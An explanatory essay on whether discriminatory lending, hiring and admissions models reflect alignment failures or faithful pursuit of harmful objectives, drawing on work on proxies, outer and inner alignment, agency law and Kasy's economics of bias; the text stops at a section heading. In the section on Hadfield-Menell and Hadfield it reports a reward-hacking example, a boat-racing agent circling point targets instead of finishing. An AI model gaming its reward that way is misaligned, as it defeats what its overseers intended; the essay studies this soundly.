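# Is discriminatory AI behavior an alignment failure or the faithful execution of a harmful objective?

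## How a model comes to discriminate: goals, objectives and learned behavior

Lenders, courts and employers use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, which defendants are likely to reoffend and which applicants deserve an interview. Some of these models have treated people worse based on race, sex, age or disability, which researchers usually call algorithmic bias. Researchers disagree about what kind of fault this is. Some say the model is misaligned because it does something other than what its owners wanted, and that better alignment would fix it. Others say the model did what its owners asked, and the fault lies in the request. A third group says neither answer means much until someone specifies whose wishes the model should serve.

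Part of the disagreement comes from the word "objective", which can mean what an organization wants, what its engineers wrote down, or what the trained model ends up doing.

### One lender, four levels

A hypothetical car lender trains a model on its 20,000 past loans. The lender is the operator, the organization that deploys the model and uses its decisions.

| Level | What it means | The lender's version |
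|---|---|---|
| Intended goal | What the operator wants the system to achieve, including limits it would endorse if asked | Lend to people who will repay in full, and turn nobody away because of race |
| Specified objective | What the operator's staff write into the system: target variable, loss function, inputs, cutoffs, rules or instructions | Predict who will pay more than five days late in the first year, from income, debts and postal code; approve anyone whose predicted chance is below 10 percent |
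| Learned behavior | What the trained model does on real cases | The score each applicant gets, and the refusals that follow |
| Outside standard | A legal or moral norm that binds the operator whether or not the operator shares it | The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the US law against discrimination in lending |

The target variable is the measured outcome that the model learns to predict, here late payment. It is a proxy, or measurable stand-in, for failure to repay. Training searches for the function *f* that minimizes the average loss, (1/*n*) Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ), where *x*ᵢ holds the inputs for borrower *i*, *y*ᵢ is 1 if that borrower paid late and 0 otherwise, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the prediction moves away from the actual outcome. The formula has no term for repayment in full or for compliance with the law, and anything the lender wanted but did not encode has no effect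 on the result.

Suppose most residents of one district are Black, and the main employer there pays wages on the tenth of the month, while loan payments are due on the first. Of 500 past borrowers from the district, 480 repaid in full, but 300 have a late mark because they paid on the tenth at least once. The model predicts that new applicants from the district have a 60 percent chance of paying late, and rejects them. This may be an excellent forecast of lateness, but the lender cared about repayment and has turned away applicants who were likely to repay. This is a specification error, a gap between the intended goal and the specified objective. It also involves label bias, which is error in the recorded outcome that differs between groups. The late mark is wrong as a record of who fails to repay far more often in this district than elsewhere.

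Real specifications can drift from their goals in small steps. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) follows a project at a company that sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a loan. One of the two researchers worked in the company's data science team for six months. A manager wanted to "improve the quality" of these leads. Staff agreed that a good lead was one a dealer would finance, but few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores. People in the market believed that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, and the task became sorting people into those above and below 500. Each substitution had a practical reason, but the two targets would have had different consequences. A model of dealers' decisions would have catered to the dealers' existing preferences, while the 500 cutoff would have hidden people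 whom some dealers had been willing to finance. Passi and Barocas report that the staff did not explicitly debate the ethics of the choice. The company halted the project because the model did little better than a coin flip, so the case shows how a goal can change as a system is built, but it is not evidence of harm to borrowers.

Suppose the invented lender corrects its label, so that *y* now records failure to repay in full, but only 20 of its 20,000 past loans went to the district, and three of those 20 borrowers failed to repay. The true rate among the district's applicants is 6 percent, the same as everywhere else, and three or more failures in 20 such loans would occur by chance about one time in nine. A model that fits those 20 loans closely will estimate the district's rate at 15 percent, above the cutoff, and refuse its applicants. The lender wanted to predict repayment and specified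 that objective, but the model predicted repayment incorrectly, so the gap between the specified objective and the learned behavior is a learning error.

It is not always clear whether a failure is a specification error or a learning error. If a group makes up 5 percent of the records, cutting everyone else's error by one point improves the average 19 times as much as cutting the group's error by one point. The philosopher Catherine Stinson argues in *Fuck the Algorithm* (2022) that maximizing average accuracy is a choice designers make, and that it tends to favor whatever works for the majority. She illustrates this with artificial data that contains no human prejudice. A standard clustering method places two center points to minimize the total distance from all data points to their nearest center. Given one large, spread-out group and one small group some way off, it puts both centers inside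 the large group, which is exactly what its formula requires but serves the small group poorly. So if the lender specified the lowest average error and got it, a model that fails a small district counts as a specification error. If the lender had required accuracy within each district and not got it, the same scores would be a learning error.

In a final version of the story, the lender's owner does not want Black customers. The owner tells staff to refuse applicants from the district's postal code, the staff write the rule, and the system applies it. The intended goal, specified objective and learned behavior all agree, which is called faithful execution or specification success. The only mismatch is between the intended goal and the outside standard, and a goal that conflicts with such a standard is called a harmful objective.

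An applicant from the district who has repaid every debt of her life gets the same refusal letter in all three versions.

Most harmful objectives are less crude than the owner's. Passi and Barocas discuss US universities that predict the smallest discount that will persuade each applicant to enroll. A university can split a $20,000 scholarship for one needy student into four awards for wealthier students, who then pay the rest of their tuition. The predictions can be accurate. On one view they describe, a poorly formed question "returns undesirable, if correct, answers". US discrimination law doesn't usually protect people on the basis of wealth, so anyone who calls this objective harmful has to appeal to a moral standard.

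### Narrow and broad alignment

Whether any of these refusals is an alignment failure depends first on what "alignment" means. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the researcher Paul Christiano gave an influential narrow definition, under which an AI is aligned with an operator H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This definition concerns motives, so an assistant that buys apples because it believes H likes them is aligned, even if H prefers oranges. Christiano allows that an aligned system can make mistakes, including moral ones.

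Christiano's definition of alignment fits a loan model poorly, since the model has no beliefs about what its lender wants. Christiano notes that alignment becomes hard to talk about for systems of very low capability. A looser definition based only on behavior is easier to apply. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), much current safety research works in practice with the definition "ensuring that AI behaves as intended", because scientists still know little about what goals, if any, today's systems have. A system that honestly misunderstands its operator's wishes can still be aligned under Christiano's definition, but it is misaligned under the behavioral one. Both definitions can at least be applied to a language model that screens résumés on written instructions.

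In the broad sense, a system is aligned if it acts in line with human values. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) describes a "consequence-sensitive" use of the word, in which behavior counts as misaligned because it harms individuals or society. This use is common in work on fairness. A survey, *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026), identified a cluster of 45 papers that treat alignment as the measurement and reduction of bias in language models. In that literature, a discriminatory model is misaligned more or less by definition, whatever its owner wanted. Some of the disagreement over discrimination and alignment is therefore about what "alignment" means. If an owner refuses the district on purpose, the model is aligned in the narrow sense but misaligned in the broad one.

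Großmann objects to inferring misalignment from harm. An "intention" can be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence, or an outcome that someone would have endorsed. Unless the relevant intention is fixed independently of the outcome, almost any harm can later pass as unintended. Once a newspaper reports the refusals, the lender's managers have every reason to say that they never wanted them, and the clause "limits it would endorse if asked" in the definition of an intended goal makes that claim easier to defend. What the managers wrote, tested and approved before the report is better evidence of what they intended.

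Within narrow alignment, researchers commonly separate an outer problem from an inner one. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines outer alignment as matching the training objective to what the programmers want, and inner alignment as matching the trained model's own objective to the training objective. Strictly, the inner problem arises only when the trained model is itself an optimizer, meaning that it searches through options for those that best serve its own goal.

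An ordinary credit model does not search in this way. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment* (2023) uses a looser wording that fits it better, namely whether the system robustly fulfills the objective it was given. On that reading, an error in specifying the objective is a failure of outer alignment, and an error in learning it is a failure of inner alignment. Some writers use "alignment" only for the outer problem. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026), for instance, defines the alignment problem as the gap between what people really want from a model and the proxy it is trained on.

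The outer–inner scheme takes the programmers' wishes as given, so it has no category for a harmful objective. LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, accounts for such objectives by asking separately whether the goals that count are the company's or those of the people its system affects.

### When a disparity is discrimination

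US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination, which partly correspond to the three gaps. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as race. Disparate impact means that a neutral-looking practice burdens a protected group more and is, as the Supreme Court has put it, "otherwise unjustified by a legitimate rationale". The Court recognized disparate impact claims in employment in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971).

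The owner who refuses a postal code to avoid Black customers commits disparate treatment, even though the written rule never mentions race. In the cases of the late-payment label and the thin sample, nobody chose anything because of race, so a legal challenge would have to rest on disparate impact. The lender could reply that late payments cost money. A court might then ask about a less discriminatory alternative, meaning another model or practice that serves the operator's purpose about as well with a smaller disparity. One such alternative is a label for repayment in full, which would serve this lender's purpose better and would admit the district's good customers.

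A difference in outcomes does not by itself show that a model discriminates. Suppose the lender approves 60 of every 100 white applicants and 42 of every 100 Black applicants, a ratio of 0.70. In hiring, US regulators have used a "four-fifths rule" since 1978, under which a selection rate below 80 percent of the other group's rate can serve as initial evidence of adverse impact. Ferrer, van Nuenen and colleagues (2020), in *Bias and Discrimination in AI*, treat such ratios as insufficient without the context of the decision. In their example, whether an algorithm that favors younger applicants discriminates depends on whether the job justifies hiring more young people than old. The lender's ratio might come from the late-payment label, or from a difference in existing debts that predicts repayment equally well for everyone. Passi and Barocas note that choosing applicants by a quality that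 is unevenly spread across groups is not illegal for that reason alone, because the choice of target variable may be rational and defensible. Equal approval rates do not rule out discrimination either, since a loan officer can refuse one woman for being a woman without noticeably changing the averages.

The outside standard can also change while the model stays the same. In April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes most of the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, reversed a position dating from the 1970s. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) provides that the act has no "effects test", the regulation's term for disparate impact. Neutral criteria remain unlawful if a lender designs or applies them as stand-ins for a protected characteristic, intending to favor or disfavor people. The CFPB set July 21, 2026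 as the effective date.

For the invented lender, the owner's ban on the postal code is illegal both before and after that date. The late-payment label and the thin sample could be challenged under the act before that date, but in the agency's reading they no longer can be. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether the lending act covers disparate impact, although it has allowed such claims under the federal statutes on employment, age discrimination in employment, and housing. On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the change, according to their legal center's announcement, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026). It was the second suit against the rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. While that litigation continues,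 anyone who claims that a lender's objective is harmful needs to specify which standard the objective violates.

### Where a bias sits and who answers for it

Stinson distinguishes the stage at which a bias enters the work from who is responsible for it. Bias can enter when someone selects the problem, collects data, designs the algorithm, builds the model or puts it to use. She argues against the view, which she takes from remarks by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, that bias comes from the data and that better data will fix it.

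Her counterexample is from 2020, when Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then ran short of teachers. Children whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for school to start. Correcting the data could not have prevented this, because the list of names was accurate. Nor was there a learning error, because the boards didn't use machine learning. They wanted to place every child in a class, but the sorting rule they chose, which had looked harmless, failed to do so.

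Stinson distinguishes deliberate discrimination from recklessness (knowingly creating an unreasonable risk) and negligence (missing a risk one should have seen). She leaves open whether the Toronto boards were negligent. The same gap can be judged in any of these ways. The lender with 20 loans from the district may have had no way to foresee the bad scores, may have skipped a simple count of refusals by district before launch, or may have run the count and gone ahead anyway.

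Wood and Edenberg (2023), in *Disambiguating Algorithmic Bias*, warn that careful distinctions between kinds of bias can deflect accountability from those who build and deploy these systems. The warning also applies to terms for the gaps between goals, objectives and learned behavior. "Learning error," for example, sounds like something that happened to the lender, even though the lender chose the data, the cutoff and the launch date.

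The gap can be hard to locate even when the facts are public. When the UK cancelled its A-level exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, the authorities used an algorithm to adjust teachers' grades so that results would be in line with earlier years. If a school had never produced a top grade, the model could not predict one for any of its pupils. On average, grades fell for pupils at state schools in poor neighborhoods and rose for those at fee-paying schools. Stinson attributes the bias to how the model was built, not to the exam records. That does not establish what the authorities were aiming for. If they wanted grades that reflected each pupil's own achievement, tying pupils so closely to their school's past was a specification error. If they wanted above all to keep each school's results in line with its record, the model executed that goal faithfully, and the complaint is about the goal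 itself.

When a model used by a lender, court or employer produces a disparity, the cause may be a gap between what the operator wanted and what its staff specified, between the specification and what the model learned, or between the operator's goal and an outside standard. Several of these gaps may contribute together.

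## The case for calling discrimination an alignment failure

The case for calling discrimination an alignment failure starts from the idea that nobody wanted it. When a model turns away good customers because of where they live, the lender loses business and the customers lose a loan, so presumably neither wanted this outcome. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) calls fairness and bias in machine learning "fundamentally alignment problems". In its example, an employer wants to choose among applicants by ability and not by gender or race, but it is hard to turn that wish into something an algorithm can follow. On this view, a hiring model that marks down women has the same fault as an agent that OpenAI trained to play a boat-racing video game. OpenAI rewarded the agent for points, and it learned to circle the targets that gave points instead of finishing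 the race.

If the two faults are the same, methods for fixing one should help with the other. But Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield use "misaligned" broadly, for any AI whose reward function (the formula that scores its behavior) differs from the true welfare of the "relevant humans", including anyone the system affects. By that definition, an AI is misaligned even when its owner uses it to bar Black customers on purpose. Calling discrimination an alignment failure is more informative, and easier to refute, when the standard is the operator's own wishes, because it then means that the discrimination came from a specification error.

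### Gaps in contracts and gaps in objectives

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take their explanation from the economics of contracts. A complete contract would state what each party owes in every possible situation, and people almost never manage to write one. Even a contract for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200 is incomplete, because it doesn't state that the parties don't expect delivery if a hurricane destroys the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the point to language models, where a complete contract would have to specify the right reward for every pair of input and output. There are far too many pairs to list.

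Contracts omit terms for several reasons, most of which have a counterpart in AI. The last column applies them to the invented car lender.

| Why a term is missing | In a contract | In the lender's model |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody thought of it | The parties did not foresee a hurricane | Staff did not know that one district's main employer pays on the tenth |
| Writing it costs too much | Lawyers' fees would exceed the likely loss | Staff knew that pay dates vary but did not pay for the research |
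| Nobody can state or check it | No court could verify whether the term was met | Staff cannot put "fair treatment" into a formula that training can use |
| The parties plan to add it later | They expect to renegotiate, or to let a court decide | The lender launches the model and means to correct it |

People cope with incomplete contracts because law and custom fill the gaps. A worker paid by the box to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase in the way, even if the contract doesn't mention vases, because breaking it could mean a bill, a lost job or a bad conscience. Lawyers would say that the contract contains an implied term. A robot that is rewarded for each box and not penalized for breaking the vase will go straight through it. Similarly, a loan officer told to approve people who will pay on time knows without being told that the law forbids judging them by race, whereas a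 credit model is guided only by its loss function.

The analogy is weak here because real loan officers have not always avoided discriminating. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe the worker's common sense as concerning "what actions society will sanction", meaning punish. If everyone around a loan officer expects Black applicants to be turned away, the same common sense leads the officer to fill the gap by discriminating.

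Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield wanted researchers to build AI that can read a community's norms as people do. Eight years later, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, found that language models still do this badly. They had a newcomer model answer exam questions alongside two others, which shared their reasoning only if the newcomer followed an unstated rule, such as writing "brimble" for "because". Even a leading model mostly failed to work out the rule from a record of past rounds alone. Extra components for inferring rules helped, but the models then also copied the group's meaningless quirks, even when the experimenters penalized this. Wynn and colleagues chose arbitrary rules so that no model would know them from training. Training data includes a great deal about racial discrimination, so the experiment is more informative about unwritten local norms than about the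 norm against racial discrimination.

Some gaps exist because one goal is easier to measure than another. Teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may spend more time on test practice and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary can work better. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take this example from the economists Holmström and Milgrom, and conclude that strongly rewarding a measurable task can damage an unmeasured one. The same could happen in lending, where repayment is easier to measure than fair treatment.

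### Christian's single story

Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem* (2020) brought this view to a wide audience. It presents gender bias in résumé screening and racial differences in bail and parole scores as cases of AI that fails to do what people want. According to Shah's review, also titled *The Alignment Problem* (2020), the first part of the book puts the spinning boat alongside gender bias in language models and the dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. These cases share a gap between what people mean to measure and what their data record. Christian points out that a criminal who evades arrest appears in the data as low-risk, while a wrongly convicted person appears as high-risk.

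In an interview, *Brian Christian on the alignment problem* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), Christian recalled starting his book with a hunch that research on AI safety and research on fairness were "part of the same project", whether the system was a parole formula with six parameters or a language model with 100 billion. About half the people Christian spoke to agreed. Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic, was one of them, and thought the problems were closely related even at a technical level. By 2021 Christian thought more people had come to agree. However, similar techniques can help with both problems even if their causes differ.

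The boat and the parole score also differ in who "we" are. The people who wrote the boat's reward also wanted it to finish the race, whereas a defendant has no part in writing a court's formula. Christian sees a version of this difficulty in future digital assistants, which the book calls "the servants of two masters", their owner and the company that made them. In the interview, Christian also said that theoretical papers imagine one human building one robot, which poorly describes a commercial language model whose maker can cut off access.

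### What happens to a good that the proxy leaves out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a missing term mathematically. They describe the state of the world by *L* attributes, and a person's utility *U* rises with each one. Resources are limited, and each attribute has a lower bound. The person cannot write down all *L* attributes, so they give a machine a proxy that counts only *J* of them, where *J* is less than *L*. The machine then changes the world step by step until the proxy reaches its maximum.

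Their first theorem is that if this process settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lower bound. If one were still above its bound, the machine could lower it slightly without reducing the proxy, then use the freed resources to raise an attribute included in the proxy. The proxy would rise, so the state could not have been final.

Suppose a lender has nine units of effort to divide among accurate forecasts (*a*), fast decisions (*b*) and equal access for all groups (*c*). The total value is √*a* + √*b* + √*c*, so extra effort on any of the three adds most when that one has received little. The proxy is √*a* + √*b*, which leaves out equal access.

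| Effort on forecasts, speed, equal access | Proxy | Value |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7) | 2.00 | 4.65 |
| (3, 3, 3) | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| (4, 4, 1) | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| (4.5, 4.5, 0) | 4.24 | 4.24 |

Moving effort out of equal access helps at first, because the other two goods are so scarce, and value peaks at (3, 3, 3). After that, the lender gives up more than it gains. The last step adds 0.24 to the proxy but lowers the value by 0.76. A manager who watches only the proxy will see improvement at every step.

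Another problem is that total value rises to its peak while equal access falls from 7 to 3, and doesn't drop below its starting level until equal access is down to about 0.2. Adding up the three goods lets faster service for some customers make up for worse treatment of others, but a lender accused of disparate treatment cannot defend itself by pointing to its fast service. A different utility function could make equal access a limit that no other gain can outweigh, though the lender would have to value equal access that way.

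Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem gives conditions under which the harm has no limit. The first is that, for any utility level *u*, the set of feasible states worth at least *u* is compact. Loosely, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. They say this fits cases in which each further gain in an attribute is worth less, or takes more resources, than the last. The second condition is that at least one omitted attribute can fall low enough. If both hold, fully optimizing any fixed proxy that leaves something out eventually brings utility down to *u* or below, however low *u* is. In their example, a recommendation system counts advertising revenue and the quality of engagement but omits content diversity and community well-being. Overall utility rises, levels off and then falls, and the same happens with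 any other pair of attributes in the proxy.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth argues that these are the wrong conditions. Neth considers compactness too weak in one respect, because on its own it does not show that anything gets worse. The omitted attribute may reach its lower bound before much harm is done. In Neth's example, true utility is happiness plus beauty, and the proxy counts only happiness. If both start at 2, optimization ends with about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, which is slightly better than the initial total of 4. Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a floor, and proxies can do harm even when there is a limit to how bad things can get. In the lender example, neither equal access nor value can go below zero, so the second theorem does not cover it.

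Neth proposes two replacement conditions. Minimal Balance requires that at least one feature omitted from the proxy is above its minimum in every best feasible state. When this holds, fully optimizing the proxy misses the best outcome. Actual Balance requires that some omitted feature starts above its minimum, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the starting state. When this holds, fully optimizing the proxy leaves things worse than doing nothing. The lender meets both conditions because its best state is (3, 3, 3), and no feasible state without equal access is worth more than 4.24, less than the 4.65 it started with.

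However, Actual Balance can fail. A lender at (0, 0, 9) treats everyone equally by serving nobody, and its value is 3, so even a move to (4.5, 4.5, 0) is an improvement. Actual Balance can also fail at the other extreme, where human loan officers were already refusing nearly everyone from one group. A model then had little equal access to destroy, and replacing the officers with it may have raised value by the lender's own measure.

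Neth also compares the features to people bargaining over a fixed sum, and the proxy to a deal that leaves some of them out. Refused applicants are much like the people left out, because they are harmed by an objective that others wrote.

All these results describe the long run, and Neth stresses that they do not show how quickly the harm arrives. A lender that fits a credit model once to old records is not pushing the world toward an extreme, although one that retunes its model every month for profit comes closer. The late-payment label also does not neatly fit Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's assumption that a proxy counts some of the things people value and leaves out the rest, because the label is a stand-in that correlates with repayment. Neth shows that the first theorem still holds for stand-ins of this kind. But the lender's mistake did not require a trade-off, since a better label would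 have served both the lender and the district.

### Did the operator want equal treatment?

If the lender places no value on equal access, the proxy omits nothing the lender cares about, and the lender benefits more the more thoroughly the model optimizes it. Whether the same refusals from the same software count as a failure therefore depends on what the lender values. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume that *U* includes the omitted good, so their theorems cannot establish whether a real operator values it.

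Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield do give a reason to think that companies have such wishes. After Google's photo software labeled Black people as gorillas, they argued that Google "cares about those values" both through the ethics of its employees and shareholders and through the damage that offending people does to its standing with consumers, investors, advertisers and staff. This is plausible for a public embarrassment like the photo labels, which anyone could see and share. But a refused borrower sees only one letter and doesn't know how the lender treated anyone else, so the lender may never lose business or investment over its discrimination.

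They also suggest giving algorithms much fuller information about what a company values, which they liken to selling the firm to the agent. This could backfire if the company cares about discrimination mainly because of the penalties. A model that shared all of the company's interests would avoid discrimination where getting caught was likely and expensive, but might discriminate where it was profitable and hard to detect.

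The reason for a gap is also evidence about what the operator wanted. If nobody at the lender knew about the pay dates, the omission reveals little about the lender's aims. If staff knew of the risk and decided that looking into it would cost too much, they placed little value on equal access. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield reasonably list saving effort among the ordinary causes of misspecification, but a gap left for that reason weakens the claim that the operator wanted the missing term.

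Some cases are hard to classify. Christian reports that an engineer complained about managers who kept stressing that models must not be skewed by gender or race. The company's privacy policy barred the engineers from seeing anyone's gender or race, so they had no idea whether their models were biased. The managers may have been sincere and not noticed the conflict, but they had also arranged things so that nobody could hold them to the requirement.

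The main objection to the alignment view is that it attributes to operators goals they never acted on. A lender that never counted refusals by race, never set a limit on them and never paid for a fix has given no sign of wanting equal treatment, apart from saying so once the refusals became public. The economist Maximilian Kasy argues instead that such models do what the people who control them chose, and his account fits this lender at least as well. The alignment view is stronger where the discrimination also cost the operator money, as it did with the late-payment label.

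### Legal duties as implied terms

Defenders of the view can reply that legal duties are implied terms of any instruction, whatever the lender privately wanted. An order to find customers who will pay on time means finding them lawfully, even if the person giving it never thought about the law. On this argument, the late-payment model's specification was incomplete even if the lender was indifferent to race, because it left out the legal duty not to discriminate.

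The law of agency, which governs people who act on someone else's behalf, supports this view. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) compare alignment with what lawyers call implied authority, the freedom to do what an agent "reasonably understands" a task to require. For example, an assistant told to send a document overnight may choose the carrier. But the authority of the principal, the person who gives the orders, "never supersedes the law", so no instruction can authorize illegal discrimination. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) examines a proposal by O'Keefe and colleagues that AI agents should reject illegal actions even when these would serve the principal. O'Keefe and colleagues reason that agency law has always assumed that human agents have their own duty to obey the law. Otherwise, principals could profit from harms they left their agents to commit.

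Researchers now treat legal alignment as a field of its own. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes the field's central aim as AI agents that refrain from unlawful conduct and carry out positive legal duties. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) reports a proposal to hold AI systems to a duty of loyalty like a trustee's, which would require them to act strictly in their users' best interests while avoiding wrongdoing.

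The reply is too broad, because it covers the owner who bars Black customers as well as the lender with the bad label. The owner's order also came with an implied duty to obey the law. Contract lawyers distinguish default terms, which the parties can override, from mandatory terms, which they cannot. The ban on racial discrimination is mandatory, so it applies whatever the owner wants and is therefore no evidence of what the owner wants. Counting the ban as part of the instruction makes that outside standard part of the intended goal by definition. No harmful objective could then break the law, because every unlawful order would count as a lawful one that someone specified badly. Riedl and Desai avoid this by separating errant tools, which exceed their users' wishes, from bad tools, which help their users harm others.

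An implied term based on law also extends only as far as the law does. If the CFPB's 2026 rule survives in court, using the late-payment label breaches no implied duty under the lending act. Discrimination law also generally doesn't cover the universities' scholarship discounts. Custom might supply a term where the law does not, but only if people object strongly enough to punish the practice.

Another difficulty is that software cannot owe duties. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) advises against applying agency law to AI agents directly, and instead uses it as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet. Unlike a human agent, a credit model does not risk damages or prison if it breaks the law. It also cannot consult a statute, so in practice the implied term applies to the lender's staff, who have to build it into the labels, inputs and cutoffs. A language model is more like the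 human assistant. According to Riedl and Desai, alignment training makes such models better at inferring the unstated parts of a request. Developers also commonly train them not to discriminate, in some cases with written rules. If the owner told a language model to reject applicants from the district because they are Black, it could comply with the law by refusing.

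## The case that the model did what it was built to do

The economist Maximilian Kasy thinks that alignment failure is usually the wrong explanation for the harm AI does. *The Political Economy of AI* (Kasy, 2024) gives the example of a social network whose software chooses posts to maximize ad clicks. If the posts harm teenagers' mental health, that is "unfortunate collateral damage" to the company, and the software still does what the company wants. The conflict is between the company and the rest of society. If discrimination works the same way, a model that rejects Black applicants may be doing what its owner wants, and aligning it more closely with the owner would not stop the rejections.

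### An employer who hires for profit

Kasy makes the argument precise with a model of hiring in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality* (2024). Let *M* be what a candidate would contribute to profit, and *w* the wage, which is the same for everyone. An employer who could see *M* would hire every candidate for whom *M* is greater than *w*. Since nobody can see it in advance, the employer relies on *X*, the candidate's known features, which may include race or sex. The average contribution of candidates with those features is *m*(*X*) = E[*M* | *X*]. If the employer hires them with probability *d*(*X*), expected profit is

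E[*d*(*X*) · (*m*(*X*) − *w*)].

Hiring a candidate raises this total if *m*(*X*) is above *w* and lowers it if *m*(*X*) is below *w*, so the best rule is to hire whenever *m*(*X*) > *w*. If *M* is redefined, the same model describes a bank that predicts repayment or a university that predicts grades.

The rule leads to a test for bias. An employer fails it by rejecting some candidates with a higher expected contribution while hiring some with a lower one, because swapping them would raise profit. If the two sets of candidates differ only in race, economists call this taste-based discrimination, a concept from Gary Becker's 1957 work. An employer who rates members of a group lower because membership predicts lower productivity practices statistical discrimination and passes the test, since no swap would raise profit. Economists have understood since Becker that competition weakens taste-based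 discrimination, according to *Algorithmic and Economic Perspectives on Fairness* (2019). Competition does not weaken statistical discrimination in this way, because it is profitable.

### Two employees and one cutoff

Kasy illustrates this with a company that uses an algorithm to promote the employees who will add most to profit. The algorithm passes over two Black employees, Lakisha and Jamal, and selects their white colleagues Emily and Greg. An audit finds that the algorithm predicted Lakisha was more likely to have children and Jamal was more likely to be caring for elderly relatives, which might make them less available outside regular hours. An economist testifies that the system is not discriminatory because it maximizes profit as intended.

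Kasy gives no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose a promotion pays off only if the employee's predicted contribution is above $50,000 a year. Lakisha and Emily have identical work records. Because the model predicts that Lakisha will have care duties and Emily won't, it estimates Lakisha's contribution at $47,000 and Emily's at $52,000.

| Who gets promoted | Profit compared with promoting nobody |
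|---|---|
| Emily only | +2 |
| Neither | 0 |
| Both | −1 |
| Lakisha only | −3 |

The company promotes only Emily, and no change would raise its profit. Because the model predicts 47 for Lakisha, leaving her in her old job passes the test for bias. If the model had predicted 52 for both women and a manager had passed over Lakisha out of dislike, that decision would have failed the test, because promoting her would have added 2 to profit. Lakisha may never have children, and might have contributed 52 after all. But as long as 47 is the right average for employees with her features, the company's rule is still the most profitable one it has.

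The 47 also depends on how the company organizes its work. If the company stopped scheduling evening meetings, it might get 52 from both women. The model treats the gap as a difference in merit, when part of it comes from a choice the company made.

Kasy leaves the legal question aside, and the economist's testimony would not settle it. If the algorithm used Lakisha's sex to predict whether she would have children, the result was disparate treatment, no matter how profitable it was.

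In a second story, a university predicts applicants' grades and sets a lower cutoff for minority students, who are underrepresented there. John, a rejected white applicant, complains, and an auditor finds that the algorithm is biased. Suppose the cutoffs are grade averages of 3.0 and 2.8, John's predicted average is 2.9, and an admitted minority applicant's is 2.85. Admitting John in that applicant's place would raise expected grades, so the algorithm is biased under the same test that cleared the company.

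In both stories the software did what its operator specified and, as far as we can tell from the stories, what its operator wanted. The university used two cutoffs on purpose. The test measures how far decisions depart from one accepted yardstick, such as profit or grades, so it cannot show whether the software did what the operator wanted. Whether the operator is allowed to act on those wishes is a separate question. Since a 2023 Supreme Court decision, most US universities may not use race in this way.

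### What definitions of fairness measure

Kasy claims that most definitions of fairness in computer science, like the swap test, measure departures from profit maximization. The table gives four of these definitions for the hiring case, where a "productive" candidate is one worth the wage.

| Definition | What must be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Predictive parity | The share of hired candidates who are productive |
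| Equal true positive rates | The share of productive candidates who get hired |
| Equal false positive rates | The share of unproductive candidates who get hired |
| Demographic parity | The share of all candidates who get hired |

The first three standards refer to productivity and allow unequal hiring if productivity is unequal. Kasy objects that productivity here means value to the employer, so a standard meant to protect disadvantaged groups ends up expressing the employer's interests. He exempts demographic parity, and with it the four-fifths rule, because they compare hiring rates without regard to applicants' value to the employer.

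If all these definitions express the employer's interest in profit, it seems strange that they can contradict one another. When prediction is imperfect and groups differ in average productivity, a tool generally cannot satisfy both predictive parity and equal error rates, a conflict that the dispute over recidivism scores made famous.

Kasy answers that the contradictions disappear as profit approaches its maximum. Suppose *M* is 1 for productive candidates and 0 for the rest, and an employer can predict it perfectly. The employer hires everyone with *M* = 1 and nobody else. In every group, every hire is then productive, every productive candidate is hired, and no unproductive candidate is. The first three definitions all hold, even if the employer hires 60 percent of one group and 20 percent of another.

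He then proves that the same is nearly true when prediction is nearly perfect. Let *R* be the profit lost compared with an employer who sees *M* itself. The difference between two groups' true positive rates is at most

*R* / min(*w*, 1 − *w*) × (1/*P*₁ + 1/*P*₀),

where *P*₁ is the proportion of all candidates who are productive members of the first group, and *P*₀ the same for the second. As *R* shrinks toward zero, so does the largest possible difference. Similar formulas cover false positive rates and predictive parity.

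### How close real tools come to the limit

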